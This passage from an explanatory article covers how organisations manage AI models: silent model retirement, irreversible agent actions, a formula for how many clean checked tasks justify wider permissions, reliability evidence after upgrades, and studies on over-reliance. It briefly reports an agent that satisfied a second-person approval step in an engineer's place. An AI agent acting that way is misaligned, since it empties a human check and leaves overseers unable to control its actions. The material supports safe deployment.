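
Some programs also hide that the provider has retired their model. Kim found a dog breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time once its model was gone. Only 4.5% of the changes Kim collected mentioned an evaluation or regression test, so most owners probably didn't measure how well the replacement worked. These were public code projects, and large companies may be more careful.

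An organisation that wants to be able to switch back to its old model needs to keep that model's prompts and settings as well as access to it. Even then, switching back won't recall an email that an agent has already sent. Anthropic estimated in February that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. If such actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 50 actions in a job would have about a one in three chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

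### Widening permissions

The break-even failure rate also gives a rule for when to let a model do more on its own. A failure rate below *g*/*L* is acceptable, and *n* checked tasks without a failure rule out rates above about 3/*n*. Setting these equal gives the number of clean tasks needed:

*n* = 3*L*/*g*

With the amounts from the earlier example, the rule gives:

| Permission | Cost of a failure divided by saving | Clean checked tasks needed |
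|---|---|---|
| Write drafts that a lawyer reads in full | 3 | 9 |
| Change the payment system, with automatic reversal | 10 | 30 |
| Change the payment system without it | 400 | 1,200 |

One failure would raise the last requirement from 1,200 tasks to about 1,900. After a serious failure, the organisation should also narrow the model's permissions until someone finds the cause.

Writing 1,200 good memos doesn't justify letting a model change a payment system. Someone should also keep checking a random sample of the model's work after the organisation widens its permissions, because otherwise the organisation would have no way to notice a rise in the failure rate.

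Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. This is understandable, because approving every step of a long job is impractical, but people may be supervising agents least where mistakes are hardest to find.

Permissions can also spread beyond their original purpose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a process that required a second person's approval. An agent acting in an engineer's role satisfied the requirement, although the engineer was no longer making the decision. An expiry date on each permission would force someone to reconsider it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, and permissions that adapt to the risk in fields such as healthcare, with automatic revocation.

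### How much of the record survives an upgrade

When a new version replaces the old one, the old model's record is some evidence about the new model, but the organisation shouldn't transfer the whole record to it. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, studied this problem for safety-critical software, such as systems that shut down nuclear reactors.

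Suppose the old system fails at a known rate *p*, and an assessor has confidence *c* that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is:

1 − (1 − *p*)*c*

If *p* is 0.1% and *c* is 95%, this is 5.1%, about 50 times the old rate. The formula is so pessimistic because it assumes that the new system, if worse at all, fails every time. A few successful tasks make that very unlikely. After *n* clean tasks, the worst case becomes:

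[*cp*(1 − *p*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)*z*(1 − *z*)^*n*] / [*c*(1 − *p*)^*n* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *z*)^*n*]

Here *z* is whichever failure rate above *p* makes the result largest. For an old failure rate of 0.1%, the formulas give these expected rates:

| Confidence that the upgrade is no worse | No tasks | 60 clean tasks | 300 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.1% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.56% | 0.19% |
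| Old record ignored | 50% | 1.6% | 0.33% |

The last row is for an organisation that starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If the organisation is instead 95% confident in the upgrade, 60 tasks without a failure bring its expected failure rate close to the old model's. At 50% confidence, the old model's record helps less, but the organisation is still better off than if it had started without that record.

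A higher version number alone doesn't justify 95% confidence. The average score fell in three of Xu and Wu's nine comparisons. Good results on private tests could justify more confidence, but the old model's failure rate is never known exactly either. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that it is too optimistic to simply use what is known about the old system's reliability as the starting point for the new one, even if the new one is certain to be better.

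A simple policy would require 300 tasks, a quarter of the original 1,200, after an upgrade that passes the private tests, and all 1,200 after a change of provider. The quarter is my judgement, and an organisation with more to lose should require a larger share.

An organisation should also restart part of the count when it adopts a new harness, because the harness can give the same model new tools and therefore new ways to fail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends keeping the harness fixed when comparing models, and the model fixed when testing a harness. If an organisation changes both in the same week and failures rise, it won't know which to change back.

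### Correcting individual reliance

Even when an organisation sets sensible permissions, individuals may accept too much or too little of a model's output. Researchers tried to correct this in two sets of experiments, with very different results.

In *Adjust for Trust*, people answered 30 questions with help from a simulated AI assistant. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each question, participants first answered alone, then saw the assistant's answer and confidence and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

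The researchers then varied what people saw according to their last trust rating. Below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its answer. Above 8, it gave reasons why the answer might be wrong. Both changes reduced the errors they were meant to reduce, among doctors as well as the public. A final experiment used a real language model, Llama 3.1, with 30 people in each group. These results cover questions on which the person and the model initially disagreed:

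| Measure | Same display for everyone | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Correct final decisions when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Always showing supporting explanations worked less well and made doctors' decisions less accurate. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before answering reduced over-reliance, but showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help.

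This method would be hard to use at work. People in the study learned the right answer immediately, but a lawyer may not learn for months that a memo was wrong. People also had to keep rating their trust in the assistant, because the researchers couldn't reliably infer low or high trust from earlier interactions. A forced pause before approving a risky action would be easier to introduce, though the study tested it only on science questions.

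In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried to improve reliance by having people look for an AI system's errors. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time. After ten reviews, most participants completed a training exercise with eight more. They decided whether the advice was correct, adjusted the words the system had highlighted as evidence, and received feedback. They then judged another ten reviews. A control group saw the same eight reviews as ordinary tasks without feedback.

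The training didn't help. Trained participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their own first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice 30% of the time, down from 38%. The fall was largest among those who saw the system's errors first in the exercise, from 43% to 29%. Participants didn't get better at resisting wrong advice either. The study took 51 minutes on average, and the changes didn't differ significantly between the groups, including the control group, so tiredness may explain part of the decline.

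The choice of training examples may have contributed, because half of the advice in them was wrong, compared with a fifth in the main task. Showing more errors was the wrong way to train participants who had underestimated the system from the start, guessing that it was right about 58% of the time. They averaged 64% accuracy with its help, and would have reached 80% by accepting every suggestion.

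An organisation that trains staff on a new model's mistakes should present those mistakes at a realistic rate. If the model gets about 5% of memos wrong, a practice set of 40 should contain about two bad ones. Before the training, staff could estimate how many of the 40 are right. Someone who guesses 25 needs to see more of the model's good work, and someone who guesses 40 needs practice at finding the two mistakes.
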